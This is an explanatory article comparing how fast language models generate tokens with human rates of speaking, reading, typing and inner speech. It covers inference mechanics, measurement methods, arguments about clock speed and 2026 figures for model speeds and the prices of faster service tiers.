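# How fast language models think compared with people, and whether the speed matters

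## How a language model produces text, and what "speed" means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Current models write tens to thousands of tokens per second, while people speak at about three. People who say that these models think faster than humans usually cite this gap, and some forecasts of AI progress rely on it. But a system can be fast in one sense and slow in another, because "speed" can mean how soon an answer starts, how quickly the rest follows, how much text a whole server produces in a given time, or how long a job takes from start to finish.

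### Tokens and forward passes

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Models split the same text differently, and the ratios vary between languages, so two models that both write 100 tokens per second may not write the same number of words.

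To produce one token, a model normally makes one forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. The network is a stack of layers, each of which processes the numbers output by the layer below. Most of the computation is multiplying those numbers by large tables of learned values, the model's weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts four such multiplications in a standard layer that have to run one after another. The first two are in the attention step, which relates a token to the tokens before it, and the other two are in a "feedforward" step, which processes the result. Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers, so one token takes a chain of about 320 multiplications. The network then outputs a probability for every token the model could write next. The software picks one, adds it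 to the text, and runs the network again.

A model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025, *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*). During prefill, the model reads the prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because they already exist, and the model produces the first token of the answer at the end of this phase. During decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, until it produces a special token that marks the end.

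A language model can't compute the next token until it has produced the last one, because the last one is part of its input. A model that is adding up a column of figures cannot work from the first subtotal until it has written that subtotal down. The server saves the intermediate results for all earlier tokens in what engineers call the KV cache, so each step processes only the newest token. This reduces the computation in each step, but the steps still run in sequence. Exceptions include diffusion models, which refine many tokens together and which *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) sets aside, and some decoding methods that guess a few tokens ahead and then check the guesses in a single pass.

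Decode also makes poor use of a chip. Each step involves little arithmetic for any one stream, yet the chip must still read the model's weights from memory. Operators therefore put many users' streams through the same forward pass, and the number of streams in the pass is the batch size. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports on a cluster of machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Per machine, the cluster processed 52,300 input tokens per second and generated 22,300 output tokens per second. The output rate came within a factor of about two of the input rate only because each machine generated text for many streams at once, and each user received text far more slowly than 22,300 tokens per second.

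### Why generation speed began to matter

A few years ago, a model was fast enough if it kept up with its reader. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Epoch AI's summary of Erdil's paper, puts that standard at 10 tokens per second, while Agrawal and colleagues put reading speed at 6. At three quarters of a word per token, these figures equal 450 words per minute, which is quick for a reader, and 270, which is more ordinary. Generating text faster than this had little benefit because the reader could not keep up.

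Answers were also short. Agrawal and colleagues summarise real traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud from 2024. The median conversational request had a prompt of 928 tokens and a reply of 41, and the median coding request had a prompt of 1,928 tokens and an output of 8. At 10 tokens per second, a reply of 41 tokens takes about four seconds.

Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, changed this. It helps because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row. Once the model has written an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length, often without showing the user the text. OpenAI, for example, bills for reasoning tokens as output but does not show them as part of the answer. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning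 before it replies, the user waits almost 17 minutes at 10 tokens per second and under two minutes at 100.

Agents add to the demand for speed. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes a command, a tool such as a search engine or code interpreter runs it, and the model reads the result and decides what to do next. Nobody needs to read along, and the tool cannot start until the model has finished writing the command. Epoch AI therefore calls the reading-speed standard obsolete. The relevant limit is now how long people will wait for the finished work.

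### Four quantities that all go by the name of speed

A server might run 100 streams at once, each at 50 tokens per second. Its serial speed, the rate within one stream, is then 50 tokens per second, and its throughput, the total rate across all streams, is 5,000. Each stream can be a separate copy of the model working on its own problem. A second identical server would raise throughput to 10,000 but leave serial speed at 50. A 2,000-token answer would still take 40 seconds to generate, however many servers the operator had.

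Suppose one user of this server sends a prompt. The model takes two seconds to produce its first token, and it writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | The wait between sending the request and receiving the first token of output | 2 seconds |
| Serial speed | Tokens per second within one stream | 50 |
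| Throughput | Tokens per second over all streams on the server | 5,000 |
| Time per task | The time from the request to the finished result | About 42 seconds, plus any time that tools take |

The time to first token is a poor guide to the user's wait when the first 1,500 tokens are reasoning. In the example, the answer begins after about 32 seconds. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models several times a day, lists this wait as a separate measure, the time to first answer token, in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*.

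On the same hardware, raising throughput lowers serial speed, because a larger batch uses the chip more efficiently but slows each stream. *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in runs up to July 2026, one Nvidia B300 chip handled 2,207 tokens per second in total when each user received 30 tokens per second, but only 592 when each user received 200. Users got their text almost seven times faster, and the cost per token rose nearly fourfold. A "tokens per second" figure is therefore close to meaningless unless it is clear whether it describes a user or a chip.

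Even a figure for one stream depends on when timing starts. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* used to measure output speed from the arrival of the first piece of text. Since 3 November 2026, the company has divided the number of tokens by the whole duration of the request, including the wait for the first token. This lowers the figure for the 2,000-token response above only from 50 to about 48 tokens per second, but halves it to 25 for a 100-token response with the same two-second wait. The company also changed its mix of test tasks that day, so its earlier and later speeds are not directly comparable.

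Time per task is what most users care about, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* estimates it by dividing the number of tokens a model uses on a task by the model's output speed. The estimate is not timed from real runs, and it leaves out the time that tools take. It does show that a model that writes twice as fast as another but needs three times as many tokens takes 50% longer to finish.

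### Why clock speed is not speed of thought

An older argument for fast machine thought compares the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain, without considering text. Nick Bostrom made it in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Neurons fire at a peak rate of about 200 times per second, while a microprocessor's clock ticks about two billion times per second, which is ten million times as fast. A more recent version appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They assume that the fastest neurons fire 100 times per second, allow 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, and conclude that a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

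Both versions concern what hardware might permit. Yudkowsky and Soares say as much: their figure is meant to illustrate what is physically possible, and assumes that someone has found the right computation to run. Neither version describes a language model, and people who apply the ratio to existing systems make a mistake that Erdil took apart in January 2024, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. One tick of a chip's clock accomplishes very little. On Nvidia's A100, a chip then in wide use, even fetching data from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks. Completing any matrix multiplication at all takes about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. Erdil then supposed a model with 100 layers and at least two multiplications in sequence per layer:

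200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

At the A100's clock rate of 1.41 gigahertz, those 20 milliseconds contain about 28 million clock ticks. Going from ticks to tokens uses up nearly all of the seven orders of magnitude.

The figure of 50 tokens per second assumes that the operator wants to use the chip efficiently, so it is not a physical limit. With the 4.5-microsecond minimum in place of the 100 microseconds, the same calculation gives about 1,100 tokens per second. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, recalls showing a 70-billion-parameter model running at 2,000 tokens per second in October 2024 on specialised chips from the company Cerebras. He also reports OpenAI's claim of 1,000 tokens per second for a coding model released in February 2026. At 2,000 tokens per second, a one-gigahertz clock still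 ticks half a million times for each token.

A chip also spends time on work other than multiplication. It runs a forward pass as a series of small programs, and each one takes time to launch. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) counts about 283 launches for a single token from Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairly small model. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026), in tests with one widely used serving program, reports a fixed overhead of about 4.6 microseconds for each launch that multiplies by weights, which adds up to between 0.3 and 0.65 milliseconds per token. When a model is spread over several chips, they also spend time exchanging results within every layer.

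Erdil drew the stronger conclusion that there was no meaningful sense in which the models of early 2024 thought faster than people. He preferred to compare total computing power, and noted that common estimates for the brain, around 10^15 operations per second, are similar to the figure for a single H100 chip. This seems to go too far, because total computing power measures how much work a system can do at once, not how long someone has to wait for the next step of an argument. A more modest comparison appears in the discussion beneath the essay. A model that produces 50 tokens per second writes perhaps 20 words in that time, while a person typing quickly writes about one. The model is therefore about 20 times faster at writing, whereas computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people. A ratio of speeds needs a stated task and output of comparable quality, since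 a smaller and worse model will usually write faster.

A usable speed ratio therefore divides a model's serial speed by a stated human rate in the same unit. This requires figures, in tokens, for how fast people speak, read and think, and for how fast current models write. Whether the ratio will grow depends on what physically limits the speed of a single stream and how far new chips and decoding methods can relax those limits. It could also shrink if developers choose larger models that take longer over each token. Past forecasts of model speed can be checked against the record. The ratio's importance depends on how much of a task's duration faster writing removes, and on how speed, the number of copies and the quality of the work combine. It also depends on which problems need their steps done in order, since a thousand copies working in parallel can't replace one fast copy on those problems.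 Researchers have tried hardest to quantify these effects for AI research, where faster thinking might bring the next models sooner.

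## How fast people think, measured in words and tokens

Nobody has directly measured how fast people think. Psychologists have timed activities that use words, such as talking, reading and typing, and a few have tried to time the voice that many people hear in their heads. They mostly report their results in words per minute. At three quarters of a word per token, dividing words per minute by 45 gives tokens per second.

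### Speech, typing and reading

The usual figure for speech is 150 words per minute, or about 3.3 tokens per second, which is reasonable for careful speech but somewhat low for conversation. Yuan, Liberman and Cieri (2006), in *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation*, analyzed 2,438 telephone conversations in English, with a time stamp for every word. They divided all the words that both people spoke by the length of the call and got 196 words per minute. The rate was 236 when they left out silences and noises, and 164 when they divided by the summed length of the speakers' turns, which often overlapped. The same recordings therefore give rates from 3.6 to 5.2 tokens per second, depending on the method.

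A speaking rate that leaves out pauses makes people look faster at composing speech than they are. People pause to breathe or to let the other person speak, but also to work out what to say next, and a model that reasons before it answers spends time on that too. The conventional figure of 150 words per minute is probably about right for composing aloud, although rates vary a lot. Individual calls ranged from 111 to 291 words per minute, and people spoke about 10% faster with friends and family than with strangers.

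Typing is slower. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, ran an online typing test with 168,000 volunteers. Most people type 30 to 60 words per minute and some exceed 120, according to Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*. That is about one token per second for an ordinary typist and nearly three for a very fast one. The volunteers were copying sentences, so these figures leave out the time spent deciding what to write. They are useful for comparing a model with someone at a keyboard, but less useful for estimating how fast people think.

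The best evidence on silent reading speed is *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It estimates that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, or 5.3 tokens per second, and fiction at 260 words per minute. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute. Non-fiction is slower because it uses longer words, and since longer words often take more tokens, the gap would probably be smaller in tokens. Reading aloud is slower than reading silently, at 183 words per minute.

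Many older sources give 300 words per minute for silent reading. Brysbaert traces this number to early experiments, many of which used short, easy passages. In one widely used test, undergraduates read paragraphs written at a primary-school level at 309 words per minute. A similar test with college-level paragraphs gave 212. Reading speed therefore varies with the text, even for the same kind of reader, and a rate measured on easy text is a poor guide to how fast someone can follow a difficult argument.

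Part of the limit on reading speed comes from the eyes, which rest on a new spot about four times a second and take in about seven letters each time. That works out at 280 words per minute. But people have a similar limit when listening, which doesn't depend on the eyes. *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites studies in which listening comprehension stays good up to about 275 words per minute. Brysbaert also concludes that reading rates are in line with the fastest speech people can follow. It seems likely that the bottleneck is in understanding language, and that about six tokens per second is near the most people can comfortably take in.

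Reading speed is still an odd comparison for a model's writing speed, because reading is input. The counterpart of reading in a model is prefill, which is far faster than writing. A person reading at 5.3 tokens per second would need about six minutes for a prompt of 1,928 tokens, the median for coding requests in Microsoft's 2024 traffic. People who use reading speed as a human benchmark are using it as a stand-in for the speed of thought, assuming that people think at the rate they read.

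### Inner speech

Inner speech, the voice in the head, is only slightly faster than talking when people form complete sentences, even though there is no tongue to move. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 adults to say the first thing that came to mind, both silently and aloud, and to time themselves with a stopwatch. The silent sentences were slightly faster, but the exact size of the difference deserves little weight because the sample was small and the participants did their own timing.

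A more recent experiment also suggests that people don't speed up much just because they stop using their voices. In *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, Kuwamizu, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) studied how the pupil responds to silent and spoken counting, and recorded how far people got in 45 seconds. On average, people reached 46.9 silently and 45.2 aloud, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they counted in short phrases ("one cat, two cats"), they reached 33.6 silently and 29.7 aloud, a gain of 13%. The gain disappeared when they counted in steps of two, three or four. About one number per second is a leisurely pace, so the experiment can't show how fast inner speech could go if people hurried.

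*The Rate of Inner Speech* (Korba, 1990) gives a figure far higher than other estimates, at more than 4,000 words per minute. This is 89 tokens per second, about 27 times the rate of speech, and would make people faster than many language models. Korba gave people verbal problems to solve silently while electrodes recorded small movements of the muscles used in speech. Afterwards the participants reported the words that had gone through their heads, which were fragments missing most of what a full sentence would contain. They then expanded these fragments into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. The figure of 4,000 comes from the word count of the expanded statements.

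Suppose someone solves a puzzle in a second and a half, with only two or three words passing through their mind, and then needs 100 words to explain the solution. This method would put their thinking speed at 4,000 words per minute, but it measures how much explanation a quick thought can generate. It also depends on people reporting their thoughts accurately and not adding steps in their explanations. The link between the fragments and the full statements was strongest for simple problems that people solved quickly, so extending the rate to an hour of hard work would be risky.

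Applying the method to a model would raise the model's rate too. A model can answer a simple puzzle in a single token, and a full account of how to reach that answer might also take 100 words. Counting the unspoken steps for the person but only the written tokens for the model makes little sense. Korba's figure is best seen as a generous upper bound on the human rate.

### Measuring information instead of words

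Words vary in how much information they convey, so some researchers count bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The harder a word is for the listener to guess, the more bits it carries.

Coupé and colleagues (2019) applied this to speech in 17 languages and found a rate of about 39 bits per second. They timed how many syllables per second people spoke when reading the same texts aloud, and estimated the information in each syllable from large collections of written text, according to EL Gazette (2019), a magazine for English teachers. Speakers of some languages say many more syllables per second than others, but those syllables tend to carry less information, so the information rates are fairly similar. Brysbaert similarly found that how fast people read a language depends on how many words it needs for the same message.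 A limit on how fast people process meaning would explain both results.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimated that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist who types 120 words per minute, at five characters per word, produces 10 characters per second. English text carries roughly one bit per character when the reader can use context to predict what comes next, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They got similar figures for other skilled activities, whereas the senses take in roughly a billion bits per second.

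The estimate of 39 bits per second for speech is higher than the 10 for everything people do mostly because the researchers counted information differently. Coupé and colleagues allowed for how well one syllable predicts the next, but a listener who has followed the whole sentence can predict much more, so each syllable carries less new information. At one bit per character, speech at 150 words per minute would come to about 13 bits per second.

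Under the same assumption, a token of about four characters would carry about four bits, so 10 bits per second equals about 2.5 tokens per second, close to the rate for speech. This provides little independent evidence, since it starts from the same kind of text, but it suggests that the rate is not peculiar to speech.

### The speed ratio depends on the human rate

A model that writes 54 tokens per second, which is not especially fast for a current model, produces 2,430 words per minute. That is about 16 times as fast as speech at 150 words per minute. Measured against Korba's 4,000 words per minute, the ratio is about 0.6, so the model is slower than a person. The choice of human rate changes the ratio by a factor of 27.

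| Human rate | Source | Measured or assumed rate | Tokens per second | Speed ratio at 54 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, most people | Aalto University | 30–60 words per minute | 0.7–1.3 | 40–80 |
| Behaviour as a whole | Zheng and Meister | 10 bits per second | About 2.5 | 22 |
| Speech, usual figure | Convention | 150 words per minute | 3.3 | 16 |
| Speech in 17 languages | Coupé and colleagues | 39 bits per second | No agreed conversion | – |
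| Conversation without silences | Yuan and colleagues | 236 words per minute | 5.2 | 10 |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | Brysbaert | 238 words per minute | 5.3 | 10 |
| Thought | Steinhardt's assumption | 380 words per minute | 8.4 | 6 |
| Thought | Assumption in AI 2027 | 10 words per second | 13 | 4 |
| Inner speech, expanded afterwards | Korba | Over 4,000 words per minute | Over 89 | 0.6 or less |

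Forecasters have had to pick one of these numbers or choose their own. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, assumed that people think at 380 words per minute in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023). AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, assumes about 10 words per second, according to the Hacker News commenter joshjob42, who justifies the number as similar to a college graduate's reading speed.

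That justification doesn't hold up, because ten words per second is 600 words per minute, two and a half times Brysbaert's average. It is close to the 650 that the reading researcher Ronald Carver gave for scanning a page for a particular word. A better defence of both assumptions is that if some thinking is in full sentences and some is in fragments, the average rate should be somewhere above speech, so 380 or 600 words per minute might be about right. There isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

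Both assumptions are also cautious, in that a higher human rate makes models look slower by comparison. Assuming that people think at 10 words per second gives our example model a speed ratio of 4, whereas the comparison with speech gives 16. Two forecasts that each describe a model as "ten times human speed" may therefore refer to models with quite different speeds.

### Thought without words

All of these rates count words, but much of human thinking doesn't seem to consist of words. A person can park a car or notice that a friend is upset without saying anything to themselves. Even verbal thinking varies in how fully it is put into words. *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) describes speech as a process in which a person first settles on a meaning, then finds the words and grammar, and then plans the movements of the mouth. Inner speech can stop after any of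 these stages. If it stops late, the person hears a voice saying full sentences, whereas if it stops after the first stage, they have a meaning with hardly any language attached.

People also differ in how much inner speech they use. In a study reported by Scientific American, Nedergaard and Lupyan recruited 47 people who scored highest on a questionnaire about having an inner voice and 46 with low scores. The groups performed differently on some mental tasks, but the people with low scores evidently still think, so a rate of inner speech would be a poor measure of how fast they think. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, who study samples of people's everyday experience, also discuss "unsymbolized thinking" in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (2013). This is a definite thought that comes without words or images. Grandchamp and colleagues mention the view that it is the most condensed form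 of inner speech, but even then there would be no words to count.

The objection also applies to the model's side of the ratio. A language model does most of its work in the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and the token it produces is only a small summary of them. Some tokens record a difficult decision, while others are commas or the second half of a word that the first half already determined. Models that reason at length may also repeat themselves or recheck a step that was already correct. A person might do the same reasoning with one glance and a fragment of a sentence.

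So a token of model reasoning could accomplish more or less than three quarters of a word of human thought, and the difference probably depends on the task. For a legal argument, which people also work through in sentences, it may be reasonable to say that a model thinks 16 times as fast as a person speaks. For a geometry problem, which a person can picture but a model has to describe, that ratio could greatly overstate the model's speed. Speed ratios are therefore rough, and a ratio of 2 or 3 supports only limited conclusions. Very large ratios are less affected by this uncertainty. At 2,000 tokens per second, a model would be 600 times as fast as speech, and its reasoning would have to be extremely inefficient to cancel that advantage.

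### Comparing computation

If words are a bad unit, one alternative is to compare how much computing a brain and a model do. This was Ege Erdil's proposal in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He divided his figure for the brain, 10^15 operations per second, by the 10^11 to 10^12 operations that he thought one forward pass of a leading model took in early 2024:

10^15 ÷ 10^12 = 1,000 forward passes per second, and 10^15 ÷ 10^11 = 10,000.

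A brain's worth of computation could thus generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, many times faster than the models of the time wrote, so he denied that the models thought faster than people. He preferred to compare whole populations. Eight billion people, at 10^15 operations per second each, perform 8 × 10^24 operations per second. If all the world's AI systems together performed far more than that, he would accept that AI cognition had become faster in an important sense.

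The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. Erdil gave no source for it, although it matches a well-known estimate by Joe Carlsmith. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. But the methods he considered most informative gave a range from about 10^13 to 10^17, and he did not rule out values outside it. With that range, Erdil's division gives anything from 10 to a million forward passes per second. At the low end, a model producing 54 tokens per second is already faster than the brain.

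A larger problem is that the division gives total throughput, while the dispute is about serial speed. Erdil rated an H100 chip as about equal to a brain, so by the same reasoning the chip should also produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Chips do reach such totals, but only across many streams that are each far slower.

The gap between total computation and serial speed is even wider in people than in models. People speak at 3.3 tokens per second, which by Erdil's numbers works out to about 3 × 10^14 operations per token, or 300 to 3,000 times as many as a model uses. Much of that computation goes into seeing, balancing and keeping the body running, and contributes nothing to the sentence, but some of it presumably makes the words better. More thought may therefore lie behind a human word than behind a model's token, though it doesn't help the person reach the next word any faster.

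Several people who replied to the essay questioned the unit. One pointed out that a chip's rating describes work its owner can get out of it, whereas the figure for the brain is a guess about what happens inside. Nobody can use their brain's 10^15 operations to multiply a page of large numbers. The same commenter added that some other process might produce the same thoughts with much less computation. Erdil replied that the abilities of neural networks closely follow the amount of computation used, so the comparison remains informative even if software improves later.

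Erdil's stronger point was that comparisons of thinking speed should account for quality. GPT-4 took longer to produce each token than GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task. If quality were ignored, a calculator would count as a faster thinker than either model. He also noted that in 1997, ordinary computers could match the best chess players only if they had vastly more time to think. Machines can therefore reach human quality while remaining slower than people, and a high rate of lower-quality output is little evidence of faster thinking.

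Another commenter sensibly concluded from this that speeds should be compared only on tasks that both a person and a model can do, by measuring how long each takes. In January 2024, they guessed that language models were 10 to 100 times faster on such tasks. That range happens to include the ratio of 16 against speech, but the commenter had no timed trials to support it.

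## How fast current models generate text

The flagship models of autumn 2026 write about 55 to 70 tokens per second at standard prices, roughly 17 to 21 times as fast as people speak. Customers can get much higher speeds by choosing a smaller model or paying extra. Several smaller models write more than 200 tokens per second, and OpenAI advertises up to 750 for one of its larger models. The advertised figures are maximums, and independent measurements are available for only some of them.

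### Measured speeds

Most independent figures come from Artificial Analysis, which normally tests the developer's own service. Until 3 November 2026, its headline speed was the median over the previous 72 hours for prompts of about 10,000 tokens. It is now an average of five days of results from prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and from tasks in which the model works as an agent over several turns. A request that fails because of the provider now counts as a speed of zero, which can lower the figure for an unreliable service.

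A provider could look faster than it is by recognising these tests and running them in smaller batches than its customers' requests. Artificial Analysis forbids this and sends identical requests from independent accounts to see whether the results differ.

The most recent figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships date from 20 October, before the change of method. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives 56 to 66 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra and 56 to 69 for Claude Fable 5.1. Each range covers five effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. Both models generated text fastest at the highest setting. The reason isn't clear, since more effort should increase the number of forward passes without making each one faster.

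The figures below for Claude Opus 5 are from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, as of 9 September. The June figures are from MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a leaderboard that republishes Artificial Analysis data. Despite the word "throughput" in its title, it ranks models by the speed of a single stream. The ratios assume people speak at 150 words per minute and read silently at 238.

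| Model | Provider | Date (2026) | Tokens per second | Ratio to speech | Ratio to reading | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 20 October | 56–69 | 17–21 | 11–13 | Measured |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 20 October | 56–66 | 17–20 | 11–12 | Measured |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 9 September | 50–52 | 15–16 | 9–10 | Measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not specified | August | 78 | 23 | 15 | Reported |
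| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 7 June | 212 | 64 | 40 | Measured |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 7 June | 222 | 67 | 42 | Measured |
| gpt-oss-120b | Median of several | 7 June | 358 | 107 | 68 | Measured |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | OpenAI | 30 September | Up to 300 | Up to 90 | Up to 57 | Vendor's maximum |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | OpenAI | 13 August | Up to 750 | Up to 225 | Up to 142 | Vendor's maximum |

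DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so several companies may sell access to the same model at different speeds. Gemini 3.5 Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line, so its 222 tokens per second is weak evidence of the speed of Google's flagship, Gemini 4. The fastest model on the leaderboard, at 1,075 tokens per second, is Mercury 2 from the start-up Inception. It is a diffusion model, so its speed comes from generating many tokens in parallel rather than from generating single tokens faster.

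Both flagships in the table already have successors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November and said that it generates output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A full 30% increase over the October measurements would give 73 to 90 tokens per second. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises that the model needs fewer tokens, including 22% fewer than GPT-6 Astra on the company's internal test of professional work. Using fewer tokens shortens tasks even at the same serial speed.

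### Paying for more speed

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell faster access to some of the models they offer at standard speed. This table shows the maximum speeds the companies report, as multiples of their standard speeds.

| Tier and model | Date (2026) | Claimed speed | Price per million tokens, input / output | Multiple of standard price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 4.6 | February | Up to 2.5× | – | 6 |
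| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 4.8 | May | Up to 2.5× | $10 / $50 | 2 |
| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 5.5 | November | Up to 2.5× | $8 / $40 | – |
| Anthropic fast mode, Fable 5.2 | November | Up to 2.5× | $16 / $80 | 2 |
| OpenAI Fast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol | August | Up to 2.5× | $8 / $40 | 2 |
| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-5.6 Sol | August | Up to 14× | None published | – |
| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-6 Astra | September | Up to 6× or 8× | $60 / $300 | 6 |
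| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November | Up to 4.5× | – | – |

Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes the service as the same model in a faster configuration, with no change in its abilities. It speeds up writing but not the wait for the first token. The price of fast mode fell from six times the standard price to twice that price within about three months, while the advertised speed-up stayed the same. As of 23 November, fast mode was generally available on Opus 5.5 and in a research preview on Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 no longer has it, and most fast-mode requests to that model run at standard speed. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI. Anthropic's price list for fast mode named only Opus models.

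Some indirect evidence suggests that Anthropic's maximum is realistic. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, compared the 750 tokens per second of OpenAI's Ultrafast tier with speeds that Artificial Analysis had reported for rival models. Ultrafast was 5 times as fast as Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies about 150 tokens per second for Opus, or 2.5 times 60. Er works for Cerebras, whose chips run Ultrafast, and Cerebras has no reason to make a competitor look fast.

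OpenAI offers a similar service, Fast mode, which it called Priority processing until 30 July. Unlike most speed claims, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also sets a minimum. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the service agreement promises more than 80 tokens per second, with a 99% target. If the standard service runs at about 54 tokens per second, customers may get anything from the promised minimum, which is about 1.5 times the standard speed, to the "up to 2.5 times" limit of about 134 tokens per second.

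The figure of 54 tokens per second comes from the announcement of Ultrafast, a still faster tier. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) claims up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol and up to 14 times the standard speed, and 750 ÷ 14 is about 54. That fits well with the measured speeds of other flagships, but it is calculated from two maximums rather than measured. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not explained its method in enough detail to show how many requests reach the maximum. Only a small group of customers had access to Ultrafast at first.

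OpenAI extended Ultrafast to GPT-6 Astra on 30 September and opened it to more customers. This version runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). Developers can use it through OpenAI's API, which lets their programs send requests to a model. Business customers and subscribers to the most expensive personal plan can use it in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It generates up to 300 tokens per second in Codex, 8 times the standard speed, and runs at up to 6 times the standard speed in the API, according to *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

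These multiples are less useful than figures in tokens per second because the baseline varies. If 300 tokens per second is 8 times the standard speed, the standard speed in Codex is about 38, below anything that Artificial Analysis measured for Astra through the API. In November, OpenAI put Ultrafast at up to 4.5 times the standard speed for the GPT-6.2 models, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The lower multiple could mean that Ultrafast had become slower or that the standard service had become faster. If Ultrafast still ran at 300 tokens per second, the standard speed would be about 67.

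OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the standard price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. API customers pay 6 times as much for Ultrafast, which is up to 6 times as fast. A 10,000-token output costs $0.50 at the standard price and takes about two and a half minutes at 66 tokens per second. In Ultrafast, the same output costs $3 and takes 33 seconds at 300 tokens per second. The higher price may largely reflect the higher cost of serving each user faster. In SemiAnalysis's tests of a B300, which is also a Blackwell chip, serving each user almost seven times faster raised the cost per token nearly fourfold.

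### Little change in flagship speed since 2023

At the standard price, flagship models don't seem to have become much faster in three years. GPT-4-1106, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, wrote about 50 tokens per second at release, but later measurements put it near 20. The size of the speedup depends on which figure is the starting point, since the October 2026 speeds of 56 to 69 tokens per second are only 12% to 38% above GPT-4-1106's speed at release but about three times its later speed.

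A single model's speed can also change within weeks. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 44 to 54 tokens per second on 9 September, a few days after its release, and at 56 to 66 on 20 October. Its speed rose by about 20% at four of the five effort settings and by 34% at the medium one. Claude Opus 5 was steadier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens per second around the model's launch, close to the September range of 50 to 52. Because measurements of the same model can vary this much, a difference of 10 or 15 tokens per second between two generations is poor evidence of a trend.

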